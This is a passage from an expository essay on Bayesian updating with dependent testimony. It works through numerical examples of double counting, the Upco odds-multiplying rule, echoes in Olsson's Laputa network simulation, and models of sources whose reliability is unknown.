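| How Chad gets his answer | Correct credence in p | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 83% | 96% |
| Copies unless the die shows six | 83% | 93% |
| Copies, then finds and corrects half of her mistakes | 91% | 98% |
| Works alone and is as accurate as Beth | 96% | 96% |

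The naive agent is most confident when Chad checks Beth's work, because his answers are then right eleven times out of twelve and she treats them as independent of Beth's. She can also give too much weight to disagreement. If Chad writes not-p because of the die, the student should still be 83% sure of p, but a naive agent would drop to 66%.

Checking the friends two at a time isn't always enough. Barnett also describes someone who asks three friends, all working separately, and adopts the most popular answer. If each friend is right five times out of six, she is right 93% of the time, which makes her the most accurate of the four. No single friend's answer determines hers, but all three together do, so a listener who has already heard them learns nothing from her.

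### When dependence makes agreement stronger

Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios can also give agreement too little weight. Suppose two surveyors inspect a roof, and H is the hypothesis that it leaks. The first reports a leak with probability 0.7 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. The second reads that report before his inspection. If it mentions a leak, he knows where to look, and he reports one with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. If it doesn't, he takes only a quick look and reports a leak with probability 0.3 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false.

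To find out what the second surveyor's report is worth on its own, average over what the first might have said:

leak: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

no leak: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17

The first surveyor's report of a leak has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the second's, taken alone, has a ratio of 3. A naive agent who starts at even odds multiplies the two and reaches 7 to 1 after both report a leak. But once the first surveyor has reported a leak, the same report from the second has a ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, so the correct odds are 7/3 × 6, or 14 to 1.

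| First report | Second report | Correct credence in a leak | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Leak | 93% | 88% |
| Leak | No leak | 51% | 58% |
| No leak | Leak | 39% | 56% |
| No leak | No leak | 27% | 20% |

The same dependence makes agreement on a leak stronger evidence than it would be if the surveyors were independent, and agreement on a sound roof weaker evidence. In the third row, the naive agent's belief is on the wrong side of 50% because she gives full weight to the second surveyor's report of a leak. He made that report after a quick look round, and his reports after a quick look are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

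In a more extreme case from Barnett, Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six but never make a mistake on the same question. They agree two-thirds of the time, and whenever they agree, they are right. The naive agent would be only 96% sure of their shared answer. Barnett concedes that such perfect guarantees are rare, but suggests that people with complementary skills may come close.

He sorts partially dependent sources by how often they agree. If they agree less often than independent sources of the same reliability, their agreement is worth more. This rule works for Beth and Chad, whose reliability is the same whichever answer is correct. It fails for the surveyors, whose agreement on a leak is worth more even though they agree more often. At even prior odds they agree 61% of the time, while independent surveyors with the same hit rates and false positive rates would agree 57%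 of the time. In general, agreement is worth more if the second report has a higher likelihood ratio after the first than it has alone.

In the plane-crash example from Pilditch and colleagues, the value of a dependent report varies with which reports the listener has seen. Reading Campbell's report first makes Bailey more accurate if Campbell is right and less accurate if he is wrong, and their agreement is worth less than that of two independent experts. But if the listener has seen only Bailey's report, it is worth more than an independent expert's, because reading Campbell's has raised her accuracy from 80% to 84%. If Campbell reports no sabotage and Bailey reports sabotage, the listener should be 60% sure of sabotage, whereas two independent experts who contradicted each other would leave the listener at 50%.

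In *Dependencies in evidential reports*, Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) criticise the traditional view of dependence as a form of redundancy because it fails to separate the structure of the dependence from what the sources actually reported. When witnesses confer, a listener can gain an advantage if she has only the better-informed report or if the reports conflict, a possibility that lay people tend to miss. Pilditch and colleagues also note that such advantages can arise without conferring, since repeated tests with one instrument can sometimes confirm a hypothesis better than tests with two.

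### Multiplying other people's odds

People often report a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simple rule for this situation, which they call Upco. The listener multiplies her own odds by the odds that the other person's credence expresses. If her credence is p and the other person's is q, her new credence is

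pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

They trace the formula to an 1857 article on testimony by the logician George Boole, and offer it as a shortcut for people who lack the many conditional probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. It gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the listener has suitable expectations about what the other person will report. For example, she might expect to hear a credence of 0.9 with probability 9/55 if H is true and 1/55 if H is false, a credence of 0.8 with probabilities 8/55 and 2/55, and so on. A report of 0.9 then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which equals the odds it expresses. A report of 0.5 has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change her credence.

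The rule can leave people with a more extreme credence than any of them started with, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who is 96% sure of the same dosage. Averaging the two would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though she has learned that someone else reached the same answer. Multiplying their odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, makes her 99.9% sure. The effect occurs whenever two credences are on the same side of 50% and short of certainty, so two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both become 69% sure.

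With several people, the rule matches Bayes' rule only if their credences are also conditionally independent. The credences of Christensen's doctors probably aren't, if they work from the same chart. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the chart gives the wrong weight for the patient, and that a wrong weight would lead every doctor to the same wrong dosage. The first doctor should then be no more than about 98% sure of the dosage, however many others agree. Synergy is justified for the doubt that comes from the doctors' own arithmetic, because a second calculation can check it.

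Comparing two juries shows how strong the independence assumption is. If jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a unanimous vote of ten is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, because only the difference between the two sides' votes matters. Easwaran and colleagues accept this result and note that many people find it counterintuitive. People may find it so because they doubt that the jurors are independent. If some cases are so confusing that jurors can only guess, a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 is a strong sign that this is one of them, and its majority of ten is very weak evidence.

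The paper gives an example of double counting in which one person has a credence of 0.8 in a proposition and two others each have a credence of 0.6. Multiplying the three odds gives 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the other two have already talked and multiplied their odds together, each now reports 69%. If the first person then multiplies her odds by both of theirs, she gets 95%, because she has counted each of their original opinions twice.

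When people share background knowledge, their combined odds can be corrected for it. Suppose three friends in Southern California know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, and none of them has heard anything about next Saturday. Each gives sunshine a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds would make them 98% sure, even though they all rely on the same fact. Easwaran and colleagues therefore divide out the shared odds once for every person after the first. Here that means dividing 4 × 4 × 4 by 4 × 4, which leaves 4 to 1, or 80%. The correction works when the friends know what they had in common before they collected evidence separately, but it can't be worked out from their credences alone.

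Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* builds on a result by Franz Dietrich, who showed that for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in this way in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The rule therefore counts shared evidence twice, just as Ahmed and Beatrice counted some television shows twice when they pooled their lists without checking for duplicates.

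### Agreement as a sign of truth

Coherentists in epistemology hold that beliefs can be justified by how well they fit together, and they have often used examples of witnesses to make this plausible. If several people of doubtful reliability tell the same story, their agreement seems to make it credible even though none of them was credible alone. Olsson argued in his 2005 book *Against Coherence* that this reasoning works only if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility to begin with. Barnett likewise says that an opinion can be worthless because its source is unreliable or because it depends on other opinions the listener already knows.

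Agreement among many conditionally independent witnesses can justify near certainty even if each witness is barely credible. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, one report takes a listener from 50% to 52%, and fifty take her to 99%. If the ratio is exactly 1, fifty reports leave her at 50%, however striking their agreement looks, because multiplying her odds by 1 doesn't change them. If the ratio is 1.1 but forty-nine of the witnesses blindly repeat the first, she should stay at 52% after hearing all fifty.

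Witnesses whose individual answers are worthless as evidence can still establish something by agreeing, if their answers depend on each other in the right way. Suppose two people each say yes half the time whether or not H is true, but always give the same answer when H is true and opposite answers when it is false. Neither answer alone is evidence about H, but two yeses prove it. This is little help to a coherentist, because a listener could conclude H only if she already knew how the witnesses' answers were connected with the truth, and she couldn't learn that from their agreement.

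## The source-independence assumption in Olsson's network model

In a group where everyone both makes and hears reports, a piece of evidence can come back to the person who found it. Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, philosophers at Lund University, built a model of such groups and a computer program, Laputa, that simulates them. Angere first set out the model in an unpublished manuscript, *Knowledge in a Social Network* (2010). Olsson then presented Laputa in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) as a way to carry out Goldman's project of judging social practices, such as lying or trusting others, by how much they raise people's credence in the truth.

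### Inquirers, links and messages

All the agents in a network want to know whether a single proposition, p, is true. In the simulations p is always true, so the program can measure how close the agents' credences get to the truth. Each agent starts with a credence in p. At each step of the simulation, an agent may get evidence from inquiry, from other agents, or from both.

Inquiry is evidence from outside the network. It includes observation, experiment, and advice from outsiders whom the network can't influence. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, give the example of a modern philosopher reading Kant, whose opinions nobody alive can change. An agent's inquiry has an activity, the chance that she gets a result at a given step, and an accuracy, the chance that a result is correct.

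Agents communicate over one-way links. Each link has a chance of carrying a message at a given step and a threshold of assertion, which is how sure the sender must be before she speaks. With a threshold of 0.9, she says "p" only if her credence in p is at least 0.9, and "not p" only if it is 0.1 or lower. Otherwise she says nothing. With a threshold below 0.5 she lies, saying "p" only when she thinks p unlikely, and with a threshold of exactly 0.5 she picks her message at random.

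Agents can send only two messages, "p" and "not p". An agent can't say how confident she is, what her evidence was or where she heard it. Angere and Olsson considered letting agents report their credences, but argued that people can't simply introspect their own degrees of belief. The restriction matters a great deal for double counting, because an agent who has done ten experiments sends the same message as one who is repeating gossip, and the listener can't ask which kind of agent sent it.

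### Updating on one message

A source's reliability is the probability that it gives the right answer, if it gives any. The listener doesn't know this number, so she has a trust function, a probability density over all the possible values from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). For a single update only the mean of this function matters. Write T for the mean and C for her credence in p. Her new credence is:

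after "p": C × T / (C × T + (1 − C) × (1 − T))

after "not p": C × (1 − T) / (C × (1 − T) + (1 − C) × T)

A message of "p" multiplies the listener's odds on p by a likelihood ratio of T/(1 − T), and a message of "not p" multiplies them by the inverse. With a mean trust of 2/3, the ratio is 2. If T is 1/2, the message changes nothing, and if T is lower, the listener treats it as evidence for the opposite claim. In a sample run that Olsson published in 2011, with characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes's credence in p rises from 0.52 to 0.82 when he hears "not p" from his brother Mycroft, whom he trusts at 0.19. At the next step, Holmes tells his landlady "p", and her credence rises from 0.41 to 0.55, although most of his confidence came from Mycroft's message at the previous step.

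*Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, 2021) restates the model in an appendix, but the last term of the denominator in its second formula has 1 − T where it should have T. The factor 1 − T then cancels, leaving C, so an agent who followed the printed formula would never change its belief on hearing "not p". This looks like a misprint, because Angere and Olsson give the correct version, which follows from Bayes' rule. Their own appendix has a similar slip in an intermediate line, which makes a report of "p" equally likely whether p is true or false, but their final result is correct.

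The derivation needs three assumptions. One is a form of the principal principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule tying credences to objective chances. If the listener supposes that a source is right 70% of the time, she should be 70% confident that, if p is true and the source says anything, it will say "p".

Source symmetry is the assumption that a source is as likely to be right when p is true as when p is false. Olsson points out that many medical tests violate this, since they may detect a disease well but often give false alarms. He also describes a meteorologist who always forecasts rain, and so is always right on wet days and always wrong on dry ones. He thinks symmetry holds for the practices epistemologists usually discuss, such as asking a friend, and regards it as a simplification that modellers could drop.

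Under communication independence, whether a source speaks depends neither on whether p is true nor on how reliable the source is, so silence is never evidence. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, call this assumption innocent, but the thresholds for speaking in Laputa make it false. Suppose that two agents start with 50% confidence in p, give their own inquiry a fixed trust of 2/3, and speak only when they are more than 75% confident in p or in not-p. After two results, each agent can speak only if her results agree. This happens 82% of the time if her inquiry is 90% accurate, and 50% of the time if it is no better than a coin toss. The better inquirer speaks more often, so the fact that someone speaks is slight evidence that she is reliable, which the listener ignores.

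### Several messages at one step

When several messages arrive together, the listener needs the probability of the whole set if p is true and if it is false. Source independence lets her multiply:

P(all the messages | p) = P(first message | p) × P(second message | p) × …

and likewise given not-p. These are the equations for conditional independence, except that here they describe the listener's own credences. In odds form, she multiplies by T/(1 − T) for every source that says "p" and by (1 − T)/T for every source that says "not p", using her mean trust in each. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, works through a case in which an agent with a credence of 0.8 hears "p" from two sources that she trusts at 0.7 and 0.9. Her odds go from 4 to 4 × 7/3 × 9, or 84 to 1, a credence of 0.99. If an undecided listener trusts everyone at 2/3, one message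 of "p" takes her to 67%, two to 80% and three to 89%.

Those figures are right if each speaker has made her own inquiry with an accuracy of 2/3. But suppose only Anna has inquired. Her result is p, and she tells Ben and Carol, who were undecided and move to 67%. If their threshold is 0.6, both can tell David that p. He hears two people say "p" and moves to 80%, though both reports rest on Anna's one result and he should be at 67%.

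Angere and Olsson stress that source independence is an assumption about what David believes, so the model contains no contradiction if his beliefs about Ben and Carol are false. They add that the agents know less and less about the network's actual structure as a simulation goes on.

### How trust changes

Each message also changes the listener's trust in its source. If a source says "p", the density she assigns to each possible reliability r is multiplied by

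(r × C + (1 − r) × (1 − C)) / (T × C + (1 − T) × (1 − C))

The numerator is the probability that a source of reliability r would say "p", given the agent's current credence C, and the denominator is the average of that probability over all values of r. For "not p", C and 1 − C swap. High reliabilities become more probable after a message the agent expected and less probable after a surprising one.

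For example, a trust function with density 2r has a mean of 2/3. The density rises in a straight line from zero for a source that is always wrong. If a listener with a credence of 0.8 hears "p", her mean trust in the source rises from 0.67 to 0.72. If she hears "not p", it falls to 0.58. Hearing "not p" has the larger effect because she thought it less likely, with a probability of 0.4 compared with 0.6 for "p". Weighted by those probabilities, the two new means average out at the old one.

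The size of the change depends on the spread of the trust function as well as its mean. After a message of "p", mean trust changes by

V × (2C − 1) / (T × C + (1 − T) × (1 − C))

where V is the variance of the trust function. For the density 2r, V is 1/18. With a tenth of that variance and the same mean, trust would rise only to 0.672 on hearing "p" and fall only to 0.658 on hearing "not p". A listener at exactly 50% doesn't change her mean trust at all, because neither message surprises her more than the other.

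Small differences in the shape of a trust function can decide what an agent ends up believing. Angere and Olsson describe an inquirer who starts with a credence in p just under 0.14 and a mean trust of 0.67 in her own inquiry, which always gives the right answer. They followed her through 50 results, all "p", using three trust functions with the same mean but different shapes. With one function she came to believe p, and with another her credence settled at 0.5. With the third, the early results surprised her so much that she began to distrust her inquiry, and from then on every correct result made her more certain that p was false.

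### Successive messages from one source

Source independence, as the papers state it, covers only messages that arrive at the same step. For messages that arrive at different steps, the model needs a second, less explicit assumption. After each step the listener keeps only her credence in p and her trust function for each source. At the next step she treats the two as unrelated and applies the same formulas again. She doesn't store what a source said before or whether it has learnt anything since. David therefore reaches 80% if he hears from Ben at one step and Carol at the next, just as he did when they spoke together, and he also reaches 80% if Ben alone speaks twice.

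Olsson (2020) confirms in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* that an agent updates every time a peer sends a message, even if the peer repeats an earlier message without having made any inquiry in between. If the agent's trust in the peer is fixed, this amounts to treating the messages as conditionally independent. The error is larger when the agent also updates her trust, because she expects each repeated message and so trusts the peer more after receiving it.

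Treating a source's successive messages as independent would be a mistake even if the source made a fresh inquiry every time. A listener who is unsure how reliable a source is should expect its messages to resemble each other, since a good source tends to be right repeatedly and a bad one wrong repeatedly. After one message of "p", she should also think the source more reliable if p is true than if p is false. Laputa loses that connection by storing her credence in p separately from her trust in the source. The table shows the credence in p of a listener who starts at 50% with the trust density 2r and hears one source say "p" several times.

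| Messages of "p" | Laputa, with trust updating | Correct if each rests on a fresh inquiry | Correct if the source repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 83% | 67% |

In the third column, the odds after n messages are (n + 1) to 1. These odds grow much more slowly than under Laputa's rule, because the listener can never completely rule out that the source is consistently wrong. Other models treat such doubts differently, for instance by assuming that a source either tells the truth or answers at random.

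### An echo between two agents

The consequences are easiest to see with two agents. Anna and Ben each start with a credence of 0.5 in p. Each has a fixed trust of 2/3 in the other and in their own inquiry, and speaks only when their credence is above 0.6. Anna inquires once and gets the result that p. After that, neither of them inquires.

1. The result doubles Anna's odds, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1.
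2. She tells Ben "p", and his odds also become 2 to 1.
3. Ben is now at 67%, above his threshold, so he tells Anna "p". She doubles her odds again, to 4 to 1.
4. She tells Ben "p" once more, he goes to 4 to 1 and replies, and she goes to 8 to 1.

Each return doubles Anna's odds. After ten returns, her odds are 2,048 to 1, a credence of 99.95%, although the only evidence in the network is still one result that justifies a credence of 67%. Ben, who has never inquired, is at 1,024 to 1. If Anna's inquiry is right two times out of three, one time in three this exchange will leave both of them practically certain of something false.

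If Anna applied Bayes' rule strictly, Ben's reply would leave her odds at 2 to 1. She would consider how much more likely his reply is if p is true than if it is false, given what she has just told him. Ben will repeat her message in either case, so the ratio is 1. Goldman would call him a non-discriminating reflector, in this case of Anna's own opinion.

Trust updating speeds up the echo. If Anna starts with the trust density 2r for Ben, three returns take her to about 28 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, because she finds him more reliable each time he agrees with her. The crude messages slow the echo down. If Anna and Ben had told each other their credences and multiplied their odds, as in the Upco rule of Easwaran and colleagues, Anna would have reached 32 to 1 after two returns instead of 8 to 1.

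A higher threshold can prevent an echo from starting. With a threshold of 0.7, Anna's single result would not be enough for her to speak. But if she had two positive results, she would be at 80% and could tell Ben. One message would leave him at 67%, too low for him to reply, but if she repeated it, he would reach 80% and the echo would start.

### Rules against repeating old news

Laputa has an optional setting, which Pallavicini and colleagues call the "new evidence requirement", that stops agents from repeating themselves unless they have learnt something. Angere and Olsson define two versions. Under New Evidence, an agent may use a link to say "p" if she has never used that link before. She may use it again only if she has since become more confident of p, either because of her own inquiry or because somebody other than the recipient told her "p". Under New Inquiry, only a new result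 from her own inquiry counts.

New Evidence limits the echo between Anna and Ben to one reply. After Anna tells Ben "p", he may reply because he has never used his link to her. Angere and Olsson explain this exception by saying that a first message is based on the sender's prior credence. But Ben's reply is based on what Anna told him, so she counts her own result twice and ends at odds of 4 to 1. After that, neither can send another message, because each has heard only from the other.

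The rule has no effect when three agents form a circle. Suppose that Anna tells Ben "p", Ben tells Carol and Carol tells Anna. Anna has heard "p" from somebody other than Ben, so she may tell him again, and the cycle repeats. Her odds double each time. Angere and Olsson mention this gap in a footnote, and describe both rules as partial fixes that don't require agents to keep track of particular pieces of evidence. New Evidence also doesn't stop David from counting Anna's one result twice when he hears it from both Ben and Carol, because neither has used their link to him before.

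| Rule | Anna's odds with Ben only | Anna's odds after ten laps of a circle of three |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2,048 to 1 after ten returns | 2,048 to 1 |
| New Evidence | 4 to 1 | 2,048 to 1 |
| New Inquiry | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1, as nobody passes her message on |
| Correct | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

New Inquiry gives the right answer in all these cases, because an agent who has made no inquiry can't speak. But which results an agent reports still depends on what he already believes, including whatever others have told him. Suppose Ben has odds of 8 to 1 for p and his next four results are "p", "not p", "p" and "not p". The rule lets him report the two positive results but not the negative ones, because his credence in p remains far above the level at which he could say "not p". Anna hears "p" twice and multiplies her odds by 4, even though the four results cancel out and Ben hasn't repeated anything.

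Angere and Olsson found that both rules could make communication beneficial in simulations where it had been harmful. Pallavicini and colleagues, however, found that their groups still polarised when agents had to make a new inquiry before speaking.

### The reasons for assuming independence

The most straightforward reason given for assuming source independence is convenience. In the fully connected groups of 25 that Angere and Olsson simulate, each agent has 25 sources, counting her own inquiry. Without the assumption, she could need more than 33 million probabilities for each truth value of p and would have to keep track of who had spoken to whom. In the 2013 paper, Olsson calls this motivation technical rather than philosophical and looks for a better one.

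The better reason for assuming independence is psychological. Angere and Olsson argue that people don't normally suspect their sources of conspiring unless they have concrete evidence of it, and that trusting by default may be the best policy all things considered. This resembles Pollock's suggestion that people may treat unknown factors as irrelevant until they learn otherwise. It is a plausible enough description of a stranger hearing two reports. But sources can depend on each other without conspiring, and Anna and Ben are both sincere. Anna also has concrete evidence of the dependence, because she told Ben "p" one step before he said it back to her. A default meant for people who lack such evidence can't justify her ignoring it.

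Some evidence also suggests that people drop the default assumption of independence when they have reason to. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants received conflicting testimony from two groups of sources. Participants who disagreed about which group's members were more independent could change their beliefs in opposite directions after receiving the same testimony. An agent in Laputa could not respond this way, because the model does not represent agents' beliefs about how independent their sources are.

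Vallinder and Olsson find source independence plausible as a default rule of thought, less plausible as a standard of rationality, and increasingly unrealistic the longer the agents talk. This concession matters because Olsson uses the model to argue that even "ideally rational" inquirers can become more extreme or divide into camps. If source independence is only a habit, the simulations show what happens when people with that habit update by Bayes' rule, not what an ideally rational agent would believe. In Anna's place, such an agent would apply Bayes' rule and ignore Ben's reply.

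Another of Olsson's answers is to reinterpret the messages. In the original reading, an agent who says "p" discloses her opinion, and Olsson agrees that it is counterintuitive for listeners to become more confident each time she repeats it. He proposes reading each message as an argument for p that nobody has put forward before. Ten messages from Ben are then ten different arguments, and Anna is right to respond to each. Olsson justifies ignoring the content of the arguments by assuming that people argue cooperatively and offer only sound ones, so only the side an argument supports matters. He supports the assumption that the arguments are new by citing experiments by the psychologist Martin Kaplan and others, in which arguments that group members already knew did not shift their opinions.

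This reading suits a group whose members investigate between meetings, but not Ben, who would have to produce ten new arguments without ever having inquired. Olsson admits in a footnote that the model does not represent whether an agent has an argument to give, and in one of his own simulated debates nobody inquires. The New Inquiry rule comes closest to fitting this reading, because under it an agent must find something before she speaks.

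Even new arguments need not be independent of each other. A neighbour might argue that there is a bear because there are prints by the pond, then because the prints are deep enough for a heavy animal, and then because they lead towards the beehives. Each argument is new and adds some support. But all three would fail if a child had made the prints with a wooden stamp, so a listener who multiplied their separate likelihood ratios would be too confident that there is a bear.

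Olsson accepts that the new reading doesn't remove the problem. In the 2013 paper he writes that on either interpretation the agents soon lose touch with reality, because their opinions come to depend on each other while they go on treating them as separate. He still defends the assumption as a useful idealisation, because nobody has shown that it distorts the results in any particular direction. The echo of Anna's result suggests, however, that source independence is most likely to distort results about how extreme or how certain a group becomes. Counting her result repeatedly does not favour p over not-p, since a negative result would have echoed just as well, but as long as agents trust each other, it always pushes their credences away from 50%.

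## Repeated reports from a source of unknown reliability

A source that never talks to anyone else can also give reports that a listener should not treat as independent. Suppose a tenant tests her tap water for lead twice with a second-hand kit, without knowing whether the kit works, and both results are positive. If she knew that the kit was right 75% of the time and that its errors on different runs were unrelated, she could multiply her odds of lead by 3 for each result. Because she doesn't know this, the first result is evidence about the kit as well as about the lead, so it changes how much she should trust the second.

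The safest way to judge a source's reliability is to compare its reports with known outcomes, as the maker of a pregnancy test does. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this an outcome-based strategy. It is often unavailable. Hahn and colleagues point out, for instance, that a court usually hears a witness speak about a single event. The alternative is a belief-based strategy, in which the listener judges a source by how well its reports fit what she already believes. The agents in Laputa do this when they revise their trust.

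### A source that either works or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann introduced the simplest model of such a source in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and developed it further in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser. A reliable source gives a positive report whenever H is true and a negative one whenever H is false. A randomiser gives a positive report with probability *a*, whether or not H is true. The listener doesn't know which kind of source she has.

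Write C for her credence in H and R for her probability that the source is reliable. A positive report multiplies her odds on H by

(R + (1 − R)a) / ((1 − R)a)

and a negative report multiplies them by

(1 − R)(1 − a) / (R + (1 − R)(1 − a))

Her probability that the source is reliable also changes:

after a positive report: CR / (CR + (1 − R)a)

after a negative report: (1 − C)R / ((1 − C)R + (1 − R)(1 − a))

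Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 50% chance of lead and a 50% chance that the kit works, and expects a broken kit to give a positive result half the time. The first positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3, and raises her probability of lead to 75%. Her probability that the kit works stays at 50%, but it now depends on whether there is lead. It is 2/3 if there is lead and zero if there isn't, because only a broken kit gives a false positive.

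A second positive result therefore has a probability of 5/6 if there is lead (2/3 from a working kit, plus half of the remaining 1/3) and 1/2 if there is none. Its likelihood ratio is 5/3, not 3. The two results together have a ratio of 5 and justify a credence of 83% that there is lead. A naive agent who multiplied by 3 twice would reach 90%.

### A range of reliabilities

Few real witnesses are either infallible or guessing. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) defend the assumption that a source is one or the other. They treat it as a minimal model for a listener who has no idea how an unknown source would go wrong. Olsson's trust function also allows for other possibilities, including a source that is usually or always wrong.

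Merdes and colleagues explain the difference between the two models with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. Somebody has picked one, and the listener must work out which from the balls drawn. In Olsson's model, she doesn't know how large the majority is in either urn, and she may be wrong about which urn is mostly red. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, one urn contains only red balls and the other only blue, but the balls she sees may not have come from the chosen urn.

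The two models treat inconsistent reports differently. If a kit gives a positive, a negative and another positive result on the same water, Bovens and Hartmann's model implies that the kit is certainly broken, so the tenant should return to her prior credence. Under the trust function with density 2r from the previous section, k positive and m negative reports from one source should multiply her odds by (k + 1)/(m + 1), so two positives and a negative still count slightly in favour of lead.

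The table gives the correct credences for a listener who starts undecided. The last column uses a formula from *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) for reports that each come from a separate source of the kind Bovens and Hartmann describe.

| Reports | One source, works or guesses | One source, range of reliabilities | Separate sources, each works or guesses |
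|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Two positive | 83% | 75% | 90% |
| Two positive, one negative | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Ten positive | 99.9% | 92% | 99.998% |

Ten agreeing reports from one source justify less confidence if the source's possible reliabilities range down to always wrong than if an unreliable source is assumed to answer at random. A source that answers at random would hardly ever give the same report ten times, but one that is always wrong would do so every time, so the agreement doesn't help rule it out.

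In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people could treat a source's claim as evidence for the opposite. Participants' judgments fitted Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. Expected claims raised participants' opinion of the source. Unexpected claims lowered it in one experiment, but a follow-up was inconclusive about whether they had any effect.

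### Global and local updating

The tenant got the right answer for two positive results by considering them together. Merdes and colleagues call this global updating. The listener puts all the reports from a source into one Bayesian network, so the calculation includes how her credence in H and her trust in the source depend on each other. In local updating, which Laputa uses, she revises both after each report and then treats them as independent. Bovens and Hartmann use their model globally, but Merdes and colleagues also built a local version to compare with Olsson's model.

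Local updating can make the order of the reports matter. Suppose the tenant's building has old pipes, so she starts with an 80% credence in lead, and again gives the kit a 50% chance of working. She gets one positive and one negative result.

| Method | Lead, after first result | Lead, after second result | Kit works, after second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, positive first | 92% | 74% | 20% |
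| Local, negative first | 57% | 71% | 31% |
| Global, positive first | 92% | 80% | 0% |
| Global, negative first | 57% | 80% | 0% |

The correct credence is 80% whichever result comes first. A working kit can't give two different results on the same water, so the kit must be broken, and its results provide no evidence about the lead.

Under local updating, if the positive result comes first, it raises her probability that the kit works to 62%, because she expected it. When the negative result follows, she divides her odds of lead by 4.2 instead of the correct 3. If the negative result comes first, it lowers her probability that the kit works to 29%, and the positive result then multiplies her odds by only 1.8 instead of 3. Both orders leave her less confident of lead than she was at the start, although the two results should cancel out.

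Local updating also gives too much weight to two positive results. If she starts undecided about the lead, her probability that the kit works is still 50% after the first positive, so she multiplies the odds of lead by 3 again and reaches 90%, as if she had used a separate kit for each test. She has forgotten that, after a positive result, the kit must be broken if there is no lead. An agent with fixed trust in a source makes a similar mistake when reports agree, but the order of the reports doesn't affect her. As von Sydow and colleagues observe, a positive and a negative report always return her to her original belief.

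### Does the initial trust ever stop mattering?

Merdes and colleagues accept that global updating is correct by Bayesian standards, but they don't think it solves the problem of unknown reliability. Updating on ten reports together leads to the same credence as updating on them one at a time, and the joint calculation uses only the listener's initial trust in the source. They conclude that this initial trust never "washes out" the way a prior credence in a hypothesis usually does as evidence accumulates. They add that what the listener learns about the source along the way has no separate effect on her credence in H.

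The first complaint is right if she allows for sources that are usually wrong. Suppose she hears a thousand reports from one source, of which 800 are positive. Either H is true and the source is right about 80% of the time, or H is false and it is right about 20% of the time. She can't learn which from more reports in the same proportion. With the trust function used above, her odds on H become 801 to 201, a credence of 80%. Another listener, whose trust function rises with the square of the reliability and has a mean of 3/4, reaches 94%. The two will never agree, however many more reports they hear in that proportion, because their credences depend on how much more probable each originally thought an 80% source was than a 20% one.

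In Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, differences in initial trust can end up making little difference to belief. Suppose two listeners are undecided about a hypothesis, and one gives the test kit a 50% chance of working while the other gives it only 10%. Ten positive results raise their belief in the hypothesis to 99.9% and 99.1%. Both assume from the start that the kit can't be systematically wrong, so the only alternative to a working kit is one that gave ten positive results by chance. An appendix to *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) proves what happens in the limit of many positive results.

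The second complaint is less convincing. The tenant's first result lowered the second's likelihood ratio from 3 to 5/3, even though she could have reached the same answer in a single step. What she learns about the kit will also matter if she uses it on other water. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, a study that separates a source's bias from its lack of expertise, applies this to people. Participants received evidence about government policies and could judge a source by its claim about one policy. The study then tested how those judgments affected their response to the same source's claim about another.

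Merdes and colleagues also doubt that real people could update globally, since they would have to foresee every report or remember all the old ones and start again each time. Global updating is less demanding with a single isolated source, because a tally of positive and negative reports is enough. It would be much harder in a network, where what a source says also depends on what others have told it.

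### Trust revision against fixed trust

Local updating might still work well enough in practice, as naive Bayes classifiers often do. Merdes and colleagues tested this by simulating agents who each heard ten reports from one source. They varied both the source's true reliability and the base rate (the probability that H was true in a given run) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times and measured the squared difference between an agent's final credence and the truth.

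All the agents started undecided. One used Olsson's model with a mean trust of 2/3, and another used the local version of Bovens and Hartmann's model with a 0.66 probability that the source was reliable. A third kept its trust fixed at 0.66, and a fourth knew the source's true reliability.

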